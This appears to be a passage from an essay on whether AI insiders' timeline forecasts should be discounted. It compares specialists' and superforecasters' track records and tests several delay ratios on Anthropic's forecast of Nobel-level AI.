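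Insiders' fears about AI are also evidence on whether they exaggerate to attract money. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften their language in public to sound sensible. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) also reports the resignation. If Coxon is right, these insiders' private expectations are at least as dramatic as their public ones, whereas people who shorten dates for investors should sound more cautious in private. This is one former employee's account and mainly concerns danger, but it fits selection bias, which works through sincere belief, better than it fits salesmanship.

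### The record so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about AI and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened.

| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to four AI achievements | 24.6% | 9.7% | all four happened |
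| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 a kilogram | $4.50 a kilogram | $7.50 a kilogram |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in every row, as one would expect from selection bias. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Moving the specialists' forecasts toward the superforecasters' would therefore have made them more accurate in two rows and less accurate in the other. Specialists gave an 8.6% chance to one of the AI achievements, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

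Later panels also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median specialist expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues' median specialist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of that kind. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, AI did so less than two years after that survey, about 28 years before the median date.

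The direction of error in AI forecasts can change within a few years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an earlier review that found weak evidence in 2021 of a bias toward expecting progress too soon. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters underestimated performance on a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points, but their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, close to the best model's score of 40.7%.

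Insiders have also given dates that were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Musk's prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. But the ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

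A forecast can miss its date and still be more accurate than the alternatives. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Aidan McLau wrong for giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. AI seems to have solved such a problem less than nine months after that deadline, which would make McLau's forecast far more accurate than the typical researcher's date of about 2054.

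*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures more systematically how early bold forecasts run. It found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Later data raised this to about 75%. At those rates, developments take 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as forecast. Todd found that company leaders' six-month forecasts tended to come true in six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast. He had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the result, but he also scores his own errors.

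People who follow the measurements closely have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but they did not, as he discusses in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from harder tasks. These corrections took weeks or months, whereas fusion planners often waited a decade for comparable news.

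Good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on its resolved questions and their views of long-term risks to humanity. Nearly all the AI successes above concern test scores, mathematics or revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

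### How far insiders disagree

Insiders' forecasts can be two decades apart. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected Nobel-level AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, whose author was sceptical of the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress stayed at 65% of their scenario's pace. Leaving aside any help from AI itself, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this.

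Other insiders, such as the AI researcher Ege Erdil, expect a much longer wait. The researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, twenty years after Anthropic's date. But they gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, so forecasters can give a late median without dismissing the early dates.

Some of this spread comes from forecasting different milestones, since a model could equal a Nobel laureate at research long before machines could do every job. The rest is real disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between specialists, and the other half from uncertainty within each person's own forecasts. If people disagree as much before they enter AI research, selection could have a large effect on the field's forecasts.

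### Stretching one forecast

Anthropic's forecast is still open and has a clear starting date, so it is a convenient one to discount. If "late 2026 or early 2027" means January 2027, the forecast wait was 22 months. Laser ignition took 3.9 times as long as Livermore's physicists expected, which would give

22 × 3.9 ≈ 86 months,

or May 2032. Other ratios give very different dates.

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Date |
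|---|---|---|
| Japan's specialists compared with all respondents | 1.1 | March 2027 |
| SpaceX's first booster landing | 1.2 | May 2027 |
| Measured progress against *AI 2027* | 1.3–1.5 | August 2027 to January 2028 |
| AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers | 1.7 | April 2028 |
| Upper end of Todd's range for company leaders | 3 | September 2030 |
| Laser ignition | 3.9 | May 2032 |
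| Starship's first orbit | 14 | November 2050 |

If the typical prediction in AI Impacts' collection dates from about 2007, AGI researchers expected to wait 26 years and other AI researchers 44, or 1.7 times as long. This ratio suits a short forecast better than the gap of roughly two decades does, because the bias should shrink as the wait does. It therefore makes little sense to add 18 years to Anthropic's forecast of under two years, which would move its date to 2045.

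Which ratio to use depends first on what the discount is meant to correct. The figures of 1.1 and 1.7 compare specialists with other people, so they come closest to correcting for selection alone. The ignition ratio includes every cause of the delay, and selection probably wasn't the main one. A best guess at the date should correct for all the causes, but that requires explaining why the same causes would apply to AI.

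Livermore's simulations failed at an energy nobody had tried. AI research faces a similar risk, because progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to judgement. If models keep designing useless evaluations while their programming improves, the figure of 3.9 could be too small. However, Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which makes a complete stall less likely.

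AI also seems closer to its forecast target than Livermore's laser was at its deadline. When Livermore's deadline arrived, its best shots had released less than 1% of the laser's energy. As Anthropic's deadline approaches, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so the company's forecast has arguably come true on time in mathematics, one of the disciplines it named. However, energy is a poor measure of how much work remains, and mathematics is only one discipline.

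The stretched date also depends on research continuing at a constant speed. By December 2026, 21 of the 86 months have passed, leaving 65. If AI doubles the pace from then on, the remaining wait halves to about 33 months and the date becomes September 2029. This adjustment would count AI's help twice if the ratio already reflects it, as a ratio drawn from recent AI forecasts might. The ratio from laser ignition doesn't include a similar effect, because the laser didn't speed up the physicists' research.

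The same multiplication gives strange results for cautious insiders. If someone now expects full automation in 2040, about 13 years away, multiplying that wait by 3.9 moves the date to about 2078. This adds 38 years to the forecast of the person who already allowed most for delay, but only about five to Anthropic's. The ratio came from an institution defending its own project, so it shouldn't apply equally to someone with no such date to defend.

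### Large, small or no discount

The argument for a large discount, a factor of four or more, depends on work that nobody can score automatically. AGI has to include that work, and insiders' track records on test scores are weak evidence about it. The companies that promise the earliest dates are also selling shares, and Anthropic recently had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster flotation. AGI researchers have also been badly wrong before. The median date in their predictions from before 2000 was 1988, though AI Impacts warns that its early figures are noisy. The argument would be much weaker if models began to choose research directions or design experiments as well as specialists do.

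A factor between about 1.3 and 3 has the most direct support, because it comes from AI forecasts that people have already checked. It suits bold forecasts from company leaders and from scenarios such as *AI 2027*, and it would move Anthropic's date to between 2027 and 2030. But the factor comes mostly from forecasts that looked only a year or two ahead. Errors could grow over longer periods, as SpaceX's did between its booster and Mars forecasts, or shrink if AI speeds up its own development.

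The record gives no reason to move the forecasts of AI specialists in general later to allow for enthusiasm, as opposed to those of the companies' leaders. Since 2022 specialists have mostly expected too little of AI, as solar specialists once did of solar power, and the superforecasters who doubted them did worse. Moving the specialists' 2054 date for a Millennium problem later would probably have made a very bad forecast worse. Their AGI dates could still be too early, since a few years of surprising results in mathematics can't test a forecast for the 2040s. But moving those dates later would require evidence about the remaining obstacles, because the specialists' recent forecasts have mostly been too late.
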